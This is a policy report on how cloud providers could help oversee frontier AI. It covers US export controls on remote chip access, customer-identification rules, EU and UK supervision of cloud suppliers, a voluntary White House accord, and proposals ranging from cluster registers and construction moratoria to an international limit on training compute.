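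OpenAI and Anthropic do rent from other companies, but those companies include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own stakes in them. The two labs also account for roughly two-fifths of the three providers' combined backlogs. A provider that reported one of these labs could damage its own investment and delay billions of dollars of revenue. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that companies with such ties have unusually strong incentives to cooperate in false reporting. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences that a provider could lose.

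The conflict matters less for keeping records than for judging them. To hide a training run of 100,000 chips, a provider would have to falsify its chip inventory, billing records and network data, and explain 145 MW of demand to an electricity company that has no reason to help. An auditor who compared these records would have a good chance of noticing the deception. But if a provider decided that a suspicious job was harmless, an outsider would find it hard to show that the decision was dishonest.

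Auditors would therefore be useful, but the profession barely exists. Avellar and Grunewald call audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers a new and relatively intrusive method, and rate its likely effectiveness as medium. The United States has no system for accrediting independent auditors to check compliance with its chip export rules, though Avellar and Grunewald think it could set one up.

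A provider may also be too eager to act. If Google, Microsoft or Amazon could suspend a lab on suspicion alone, it could use safety as a pretext to delay a competitor's training run.

### What each role still needs

| Role | Possible now | Needs new technique | Needs new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protection against most opportunistic attackers | Protection against the most capable states | Binding security standards for sites that hold frontier models |
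| Record keeper | Records of large customers, their chips and their hours | Little | A duty to keep comparable records, and a regulator entitled to combine them |
| Verifier | Identity checks, estimates of total compute, recognition of undisguised training | Reliable classification of disguised work; proof of data and tests without disclosure | Truthful declarations by customers and independent audits of providers |
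| Enforcer | Suspension of an account or a job | A way to block a particular model on rented machines | Authority to order a halt, a right of appeal, and rules on who pays for mistakes |

Record keeping is the closest to ready because providers already have the data. A government could begin with the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips.

A regulator could now verify identities and total compute, but it would have to rely on a lab's own account of its training data and test results. Chips that securely counted their own operations would give better totals, especially when a lab owns the machines. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, that would happen between about 2032 and 2034.

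Providers can already protect customers against ordinary criminals, but better security against states requires years of technical work. Enforcement needs less technical work. A provider can already suspend an account, but a government that wants it to do so for safety reasons has to define the violation, decide who gives the order and let the lab challenge it quickly. The government should also not let the provider make the decision when it owns part of the lab or sells a competing model, as is now the case for most frontier labs.

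## What does the law already require of cloud providers?

Cloud providers already have legal duties, but most are meant to keep China from getting American chips or to keep banks running. No government has yet made cloud providers responsible for enforcing AI safety rules. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States bind the company that develops a model.

### AI laws bind the developer

Three laws set the main safety duties for frontier models in the European Union, California and New York:

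| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same group, after amendments in 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP of training | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |
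| Start | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What a company that only rents out machines owes | Nothing directly | Nothing | Nothing |

The customer in the last section, whose 30-day run crossed both thresholds, would have to assess its model's dangers and report serious incidents. Its cloud provider wouldn't have to do either, or even find out that the customer had trained a model.

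Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta can fall under these laws as developers of their own models. In Europe, a host can also become a developer by modifying someone else's model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Amazon only offers Claude on Bedrock, the developer's duties stay with Anthropic.

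Some duties reach cloud providers indirectly, through their contracts with AI labs. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk general-purpose model to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, so a lab that rents its machines has to write this requirement into its contract with the provider. If the provider's security fails, any case the regulator brings under the Act is against the lab.

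California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut off those customers' compute. SB 53, passed a year later, left those duties out.

### Nearly six years without a customer-identification rule

Since 19 January 2021, the day before Donald Trump's first term ended, the United States has been trying to write a rule that would make cloud providers verify foreign customers. Trump's Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to propose the rule because hackers abroad were renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving on before investigators could get the evidence.

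President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help hackers. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to tell the government where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The interim threshold was 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100 chips can do with 16-bit numbers. This was the closest the country has come to a register of AI infrastructure.

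The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, combined the customer checks from both orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses, according to Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024). It would also have required providers to make foreign companies that resell their services run the same checks.

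A company can hide behind a subsidiary, so the proposal covered "beneficial owners", the people behind an account. Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024) defines these as people who have substantial control of the customer or own at least 25% of it. Five partners with 20% each would therefore not meet the ownership test, though any of them who ran the company would still count. The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries if it had reasonable grounds to suspect malicious hacking, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024).

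Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and no final rule is known to have followed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in a version based on a March 2025 copy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, removing the basis for reporting foreign training runs and ending the reporting of large clusters. Trump's 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, is still in force, so Commerce could still finalize them.

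American providers must obey sanctions law, which bars them from serving people and companies on the Treasury's blacklist. But they have no general duty to find out who is renting a large number of chips, or why.

### From shipping chips to renting them

Export law developed faster, but it also left cloud computing unregulated for years. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an official opinion that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014, which is why Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that export controls barred them from buying after 2022.

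Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of the computing power went to customers in China. The US government has alleged that Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

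The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that would also have limited where hyperscalers could build. An American company with the broadest permission would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

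On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled chips in the same way as their export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced and passed by both chambers.

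The administration then acted without Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers compute for companies whose parent is based in one of those places.

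A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a nearly identical figure from TechCrunch of about 750. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need just over a year to reach the EU's compute threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. The export rule therefore covers clusters far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time.

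Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company. A supplier who knows this now needs a licence to send the site more chips. The data centre also needs a licence to keep serving the customer, and has until 17 February 2027 to get one if the arrangement began before the rule. Renting through a Singaporean company wouldn't avoid these requirements if that company was training a model for the Chinese one. However, a customer that used the chips only to recommend products or videos would be exempt, provided someone filed a report.

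The rule also relies on customer checks. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a chip seller must find out how a foreign data centre operator checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't answer, the law presumes the seller knew of the forbidden use. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that wants more Nvidia chips may therefore have to examine its customers more closely than American law requires of one in Virginia.

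The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. American-owned recipients are exempt if the parties meet reporting duties, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as monthly. The exemption gives Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle an advantage over local cloud companies, which have to wait for a licence.

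### Weak points in the export rule

A company might be able to get round the limit by splitting its work across data centres. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Five unconnected data centres could apparently each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. If the company then connected the machines to train one model, the sites might become linked, but none of the five operators would necessarily know.

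The rule also seems to leave out chips inside the United States. Someone needs a licence only to send chips abroad, or to move them or change their use once they are there. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia does none of these things. The unfinished customer-identification rule would at least have required the provider to identify the company. The Remote Access Security Act could fill the gap more directly by regulating remote use itself.

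The bureau's authority to issue the rule is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that lobbying as evidence that the bureau lacked the authority. The government's best reply is that the rule still regulates chips by attaching conditions to their shipment and later use, which export law has long allowed.

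The bureau's interpretation of an earlier rule may cause companies more trouble. It now maintains that its October 2023 rule already covered chips sent abroad if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It has told companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. The National Law Review's article mocks the interpretation as a claim that the ban had been there all along. Nvidia has told buyers it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, the same threshold the bureau uses.

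The bureau also has few people to check any of this. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would be enough. They cite a 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, after the real ones had gone to China. Rented chips are even harder to police, since a forbidden customer can use them remotely.

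Records of the chips in foreign data centres will probably get worse. Under an earlier programme, approved foreign data centres kept inventories of their chips and reported to the bureau twice a year. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule abolished that programme along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Europe and Britain supervise clouds as suppliers to banks

European financial regulators have the clearest right to inspect a hyperscaler. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets them supervise technology companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system. In November 2025 they published a first list of 19 critical suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

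One of three EU financial authorities leads the supervision of each provider and can demand documents, question staff and inspect data centres and offices. It may also inspect sites outside the EU that serve European financial companies, if the provider agrees and the host country doesn't object. The examiners look at security, backups, incident handling and whether customers can move their data elsewhere.

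A provider that refuses information or an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with €300 billion of yearly revenue, that comes to

€300 billion ÷ 365 × 0.01 ≈ €8.2 million a day,

or about €1.5 billion over the full period. But the penalty enforces the supervisor's right to look, not its advice. A provider can reject a recommendation if it explains why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, which might hurt the banks as much as the provider.

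Britain's version, the critical third parties regime, took effect in January 2025. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can require designated suppliers to test how they would cope with a serious disruption and to report major incidents. They can also order investigations and restrict a supplier's work for financial companies. But the Treasury has to designate a supplier first, and it had designated none by January 2026, when Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to name the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

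Both regimes are well suited to an outage like Amazon's in October 2025. Supervisors could also use them to find weak security in buildings that hold model weights. But the regimes give supervisors no mandate to ask what a lab is training in those buildings, and they may not apply at all to a cluster that serves no bank.

Two other EU laws apply to cloud providers whether or not they serve banks. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, requires them to manage security risks and to give an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. From 12 January 2027, the Data Act will ban charges for switching to another provider, which goes further than the concessions Britain's competition regulator got from Amazon and Microsoft.

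The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act mainly aims to get data centres built rather than to supervise the AI that runs in them. When the European Commission announced its plans for the law in 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits for efficient sites. It also wanted secure European cloud services for sensitive public work. If the proposal becomes law, it might bring more machines under European jurisdiction.

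### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with runaway agents, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should test those controls, an independent auditor should check them, and a committee of the board should receive the results.

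Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Trump AI accord. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, and neither company is known to have joined since. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The missing signatures matter less than they may seem to, because the accord covers companies that develop and deploy frontier models and doesn't commit cloud providers to checking their customers or reporting large clusters. Amazon's signature would mostly have affected Amazon's own models. Its commitments would also have been hard to enforce, since the accord has no penalties and Trump called it only "morally binding". The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* calls the document thin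 on details. But the signatories agreed to develop industry standards together, and the text allows for lawmakers to adopt them later. If those include standards for hosting, two of the largest hosts will have had no formal part in writing them.

### Which governments can reach the machines

A government can most easily enforce a rule on machines in its own territory, because it can send inspectors or cut off the power. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps where cloud providers' machines were in October 2023. It lists every "region", or local group of data centres, that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered to the public, and which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each.

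They found 187 regions in 39 countries or territories. Only 101 regions, in 30 places, offered any of the AI chips they looked for:

| Location | Regions with AI chips | Regions with the H100, then the newest chip |
|---|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 27 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 8 |
| European Union | 11 | 1 (in the Netherlands) |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | 11 | 0 |
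| Everywhere else | 30 | 0 |

The researchers call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", and those whose older chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". The rest of the world is the "Compute Desert". Most countries had no public cloud region of any kind. A country in the South could set conditions on how companies run AI within its borders but would have little direct say over how they train it.

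The study counts regions, not chips, so a site with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out Google's TPUs and private clusters such as Meta's. Experts interviewed for the study thought that counting chips would show a larger American lead. Epoch AI's later finding that Chinese owners hold only a small share of the world's AI compute is consistent with that view.

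The map is also three years old. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with AI chips, and it is now building one of the largest AI projects in the world. Malaysia had one region, with old chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia can require this because the machines are on its soil, even if an American company owns them.

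However, hosting a data centre gives a country less control over it than it once did. Under the November export rule, the United States claims authority over American-designed chips in Malaysia long after the sale. It can also give orders to the parent companies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities can demand data that these companies store abroad. The EU can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people, wherever the model was trained. Washington may therefore have more influence over a hyperscaler's data centre abroad than the local regulator does.

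| Duty | Law or agreement | Who is bound | Status, early December 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess frontier models and report incidents | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | Model developers | First two in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 | No direct duty for a company that only rents out machines |
| Identify foreign cloud customers | US proposed rule of January 2024 | American providers and their foreign resellers | Not known to be final | No general duty to know who rents chips in the US |
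| Report very large clusters | US order of October 2023 | Owners of the clusters | Revoked in January 2025 | No federal register of AI infrastructure |
| Get a licence before giving Chinese companies large amounts of compute abroad | US export rule of November 2026 | Chip sellers and overseas data centres | In force; 90 days for existing arrangements | Chips inside the US, unlinked sites, disputed legal authority |
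| Follow controls on remote use of chips | Remote Access Security Act | Companies that provide the access | Passed by the House only | Lapses in January 2027 unless the Senate acts |
| Keep financial services running (EU) | DORA | 19 suppliers on the first list, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle | In force | Concerns banks' operations, not what labs train |
| Keep financial services running (UK) | Critical third parties regime | Suppliers the Treasury designates | In force; none designated by January 2026 | No effect on a provider until designation |
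| Manage security risks and report incidents | NIS2 | Cloud and data-centre companies in the EU | In force | Protects networks, without judging the models on them |
| Duties not yet settled; mainly meant to expand capacity | Cloud and AI Development Act | Not yet settled | Proposed | Main aim is construction, not AI safety |
| Set up internal controls and outside audits | White House accord | Six companies, including Google and Meta | Voluntary | No penalties; Amazon and Microsoft haven't signed |

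## Which stronger forms of oversight have been proposed?

In the United States, a cloud company can open the world's largest AI cluster without telling any federal agency how powerful it is or which lab will use it. People who find this too lax have proposed rules on who may own these clusters, how owners must run them, and whether anyone may build more.

The proposals are easier to compare using a hypothetical cloud company that has nearly finished a 3 GW cluster and will rent all of it to a single lab. Filled with GB200 chips, the cluster would hold the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s, twice OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Running at a third of its peak 16-bit speed, it would pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 hours.

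### Rules borrowed from railways

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University research group, wants Congress to regulate cloud companies much as it once regulated railways and telephone networks. For example, a 1906 law separated railways from coal mines so that a railway couldn't favour its own coal. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes sample text for a federal law with six policies.

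The most drastic proposal is structural separation. A company that rents out computing capacity and development platforms could not also own AI models, AI applications or finished software that depends on them. Amazon would have to separate from AWS, and the two could not share staff or directors. Neutrality rules would require a cloud company to serve anyone who wants to be a customer and forbid it from using prices or service to harm a competitor. Customers could also move their data and connect different clouds more easily.

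The other three policies concern security. The government would designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, limit ownership by foreign adversaries and require providers to verify their customers. An agency would decide which side of the separation each of a provider's hundreds of products belonged on, but the duty to separate would apply even before it decided. Small companies would not be exempt.

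Ramzanali's proposals mainly address market power and the country's dependence on a few providers. A cloud company that treats all customers equally could still rent 3 GW of data center capacity to a careless lab.

Ramzanali argues that a forced break-up need not destroy value for investors, because shareholders would exchange one asset for another and a separate AWS might win customers who dislike buying from a competitor. The argument is less convincing on who would pay for new data centres. At its third-quarter rate, AWS's operating profit would cover only about a third of Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026. Not all of that spending goes to AWS, but a separate AWS would probably have to borrow more or build less. People who want a slower build-out may see building less as a benefit.

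Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* includes the example of a developer on Amazon's Bedrock who can't get OpenAI's models there. Contracts have already solved this problem, as OpenAI has been free to sell through any cloud since April 2026.

### Supervision like a big bank's

In 2019, two House Democrats, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Treasury to consider whether AWS, Azure and Google Cloud were systemically important to the financial system. They were worried about banks' reliance on these companies. The same approach could cover AI hosting, though it has no plan as detailed as Ramzanali's.

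Bank supervisors make the largest banks hold extra capital, pass stress tests and write "living wills", which are plans for failing without causing others to fail. A supervisor of AI hosting could similarly ask a cloud provider what would happen if one of its regions went offline, someone stole a lab's model weights or its largest customer stopped paying. It could then require better security, a plan for moving customers elsewhere or spare capacity. In the United States, a council of existing regulators could choose which companies to supervise, and a technical agency could examine them. Europe and Britain could extend their existing supervision of banks' technology suppliers to AI hosting.

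Requiring the 3 GW cluster to keep a tenth of its machines free as spare capacity would cost its owner $3 billion to $3.6 billion a year, based on Cleanview's estimate of what such sites earn.

International bank rules offer one way to judge which companies might qualify. Under these rules, a bank counts as globally important if its average share of several kinds of activity reaches about 1.3%. Judged on AI compute alone, all five hyperscalers would exceed that threshold, as would CoreWeave, with roughly 4% of the world total, and SpaceXAI, with almost 3%.

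Economists have long worried that a label like this leads lenders to expect the government to rescue the company, which could then borrow more cheaply than its smaller competitors and take more risks. Defenders of bank supervision answer that the extra requirements offset this advantage and make a rescue less likely. Bank supervision has a mixed record. Federal Reserve staff identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but didn't make the bank fix them in time.

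Bank-style supervision also wouldn't cover dangerous models unless the law extended it to them. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A supervisor of cloud hosts could use that power, but it would need staff who can assess both AI models and balance sheets.

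### A register of large clusters

A register would require much less of owners. They would tell the government where a large cluster is, how much computing power it has and who uses it. Inspectors could check this information. President Biden's 2023 executive order required part of this until President Trump revoked it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues have also suggested an international register of the chips themselves.

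The closest current bill is H.R. 9183, which would require operators of AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). An operator that was six months late could be fined, though the bill doesn't set an amount. Operators wouldn't have to report who rents the chips or why, but Congress could add those questions to a form they already had to fill in.

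Fifty megawatts is a reasonable threshold for registering data centers. A site that used all that power for GB200s and their supporting equipment could pass 10^26 FLOP in about eight weeks at a third of its peak 16-bit speed. Biden's threshold, 10^20 operations a second, corresponds to about 145 MW of H100s but only 83 MW of GB200s. As chips do more computation per watt, a fixed power threshold will leave more computing capacity unregistered every year, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it.

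Inspectors also need penalties large enough to deter big companies. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. The legislative tracker Congress Docket puts the bill's minimum fine at $1 million a day. The 3 GW cluster could earn $82 million to $99 million a day, so its owner could accept that fine as a routine expense of about 1% of that income.

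Civil-liberties lawyers have good grounds to object if officials can search private premises whenever they like. In 2015, the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that forced hotels to show police their guest registers without a chance to object before a neutral judge. Supporters of a register of computing clusters can answer that it would mainly contain facts about buildings and very large customers, and that owners could challenge an inspection before it happened, though the law would have to include that right.

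A public list of clusters could also help attackers. However, anyone with satellite images can already find a gigawatt site, so keeping the list secret would protect customers' names and security arrangements more than locations.

### A halt on construction

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Bernie Sanders introduced alone on 25 March, would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

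The halt has no set end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release and spread the economic gains from AI to workers. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let affected communities reject them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the halt.

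Meanwhile, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, backed by subpoenas and inspections. The bill sets no fine for building anyway, although the department could make future permits depend on compliance. Labs could keep training on machines already in place.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June. At the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed 15 Democratic sponsors and no action since the bill went to committee. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary, counts 20 co-sponsors besides Ocasio-Cortez after the November elections. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

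Support for a national moratorium on data centers is growing. Frank Pallone, who may lead the House committee responsible for energy, backed one in June (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). Other leading House Democrats joined him in mid-November (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*).

On 11 November, Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a halt to construction. His office wants the halt to last until Congress guarantees "no rate increases", according to a Washington Examiner article reproduced on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Sanders also wants federal review of AI products. A compromise on Hawley's terms could therefore let construction resume without a new AI safety law.

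Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. If President Trump vetoed a halt and every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. One Democratic senator, John Fetterman, has already refused to support a halt because he thinks it would give China the lead in AI.

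The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says a halt would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs and reduce local tax revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The bill's definition partly addresses these concerns, because it would still allow an air-cooled data centre with ordinary racks to expand if it didn't run AI at scale. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argue that voluntary promises haven't protected the public and that lawmakers need time to understand the risks.

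The bill also addresses Fetterman's objection. It would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so companies could not ship the chips abroad instead. The ban would take effect immediately, before the United States had such laws itself, and would initially stop sales to nearly every ally. It could not stop China from building with its own chips.

Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), calls a national halt "blunt and economically costly" and would rather make developers pay for the power plants and lines they need. Congress is much closer to agreeing on that than on a halt. The House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which asks state regulators to consider such rules for sites above 100 MW, but Senate Democrats then blocked it.

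Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a broader bill on electricity costs, water and secret deals with local officials. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he has mentioned fines of up to $15 million a day for companies that don't cover their costs. These measures address complaints about utility bills more directly than a halt would, but they wouldn't give safety researchers more time.

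Other Democrats would limit only where companies build. ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* describes two House bills that would keep data centres off land managed by federal agencies. The bills would not affect a company with private land and its own power.

### A limit that crosses borders

A halt on construction would still let companies train ever more capable models on existing clusters. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, therefore introduced a separate bill in September to pause the training itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules. Heffernan puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 FLOP and reports that neither chamber has held a hearing.

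One country's pause does little to stop another from continuing, so in 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building AI that humans can't control. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor smaller ones and move any cluster larger than about 16 H100s to a declared site. A technical body would track chips and inspect sites, somewhat as international inspectors check nuclear material.

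The limit of 10^24 FLOP is very strict. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much compute, and the 3 GW cluster would reach the limit in 14 minutes. The limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved, so the draft restricts some research on better training methods too. This makes it much more intrusive than a rule about machines, because scientists would have to accept limits on what they may study and publish.

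Sceptics of the treaty expect a state to cheat, either by using a secret cluster or by spreading a training run over many small sites. Supporters reply that inspectors could track the chips, because so few companies make them. Tracking would be most reliable for new chips, but millions have already been sold, some of them to smugglers.

Industry leaders may be more open to a verified pause than to a national one. The findings in the U.S. Senate moratorium bill cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had stopped too. Inspectors could confirm that they had. But the new U.S.-China channel covers only AI incidents, so an agreement to let each country's experts inspect the other's data centres still looks remote.

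### Public machines instead of private rules

Governments could also own some of the computers. In a 2024 paper that Ramzanali recommends, Joel Dodge proposes a public cloud built under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct and finance industrial production. A more modest official plan from 2021 proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve to give researchers computing power in emergencies.

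A publicly funded cloud could give universities, start-ups and safety testers machines that no competing lab controls, but it would be hard to make as large as the computing capacity the biggest customers use. In 2025, the European Commission planned up to five AI "gigafactories", partly funded by governments, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five used GB200s, together they would have the computing power of about 1.3 million H100s, roughly three-quarters of what OpenAI alone used at the end of that year.

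A free-market economist would add that governments build slowly and would mostly buy from Nvidia and the same few suppliers. Supporters can fairly reply that a research cluster doesn't have to match OpenAI's to be useful for testing models. But running one wouldn't give the government any information about a private 3 GW cluster.

### The same tests for every design

Most entries in this table are judgements, because no government has run any of the five regulatory designs on AI at full strength.

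| Test | Utility rules | Bank-style supervision | Register and inspections | National halt | International limit | Public computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Little direct effect | Better security | Earlier warning | Slower growth of compute | Large, if states comply | More independent testing |
| Competition | Large gain | Little gain | Little effect | Less new capacity for everyone | No race above the limit | Help for small developers |
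| Resilience | Easier to switch providers | Large gain | Shows where machines are concentrated | No new spare capacity | Little effect | A modest reserve |
| Cost | High | High | Low | Very high | Very high | High for taxpayers |
| Information needed | Ownership, prices, contracts | Finances, security, customers | Location, power, chips, users | Size and state of building work | Nearly all advanced chips and their use | Little |
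| Ease of moving abroad | Low for sales to Americans | Moderate | Moderate | High without export controls | Low if all major states join | Doesn't apply |
| Danger of entrenching incumbents | Low | High | Low | High | High | Low |
| Time to set up | Several years, with lawsuits | Several years | About a year | At once, after a hard vote | Many years, if ever | Two years or more |

The five regulatory designs would treat the 3 GW cluster very differently:

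| Design | Who has to know | Who can refuse | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility rules | The provider must verify the lab's identity | A regulator or court | The provider owns the lab, or favours it to harm a competitor |
| Bank-style supervision | The supervisor, before opening | The supervisor | Weak security, or no plan for losing the site or the customer |
| Register and inspections | The agency that keeps the register | Nobody, if the declaration is complete | A false or missing declaration can bring a fine |
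| National halt | The Energy Department | Congress has already refused | Builders are still at work |
| International limit | The national authority and foreign inspectors | Either of them | The lab plans a run above the limit |

The halt in the U.S. Senate bill would probably stop the company from installing its last server racks, because the bill counts racks as part of a data centre. If the company had finished installing them the day before the bill became law, it could open the cluster and let the lab train whatever it liked.

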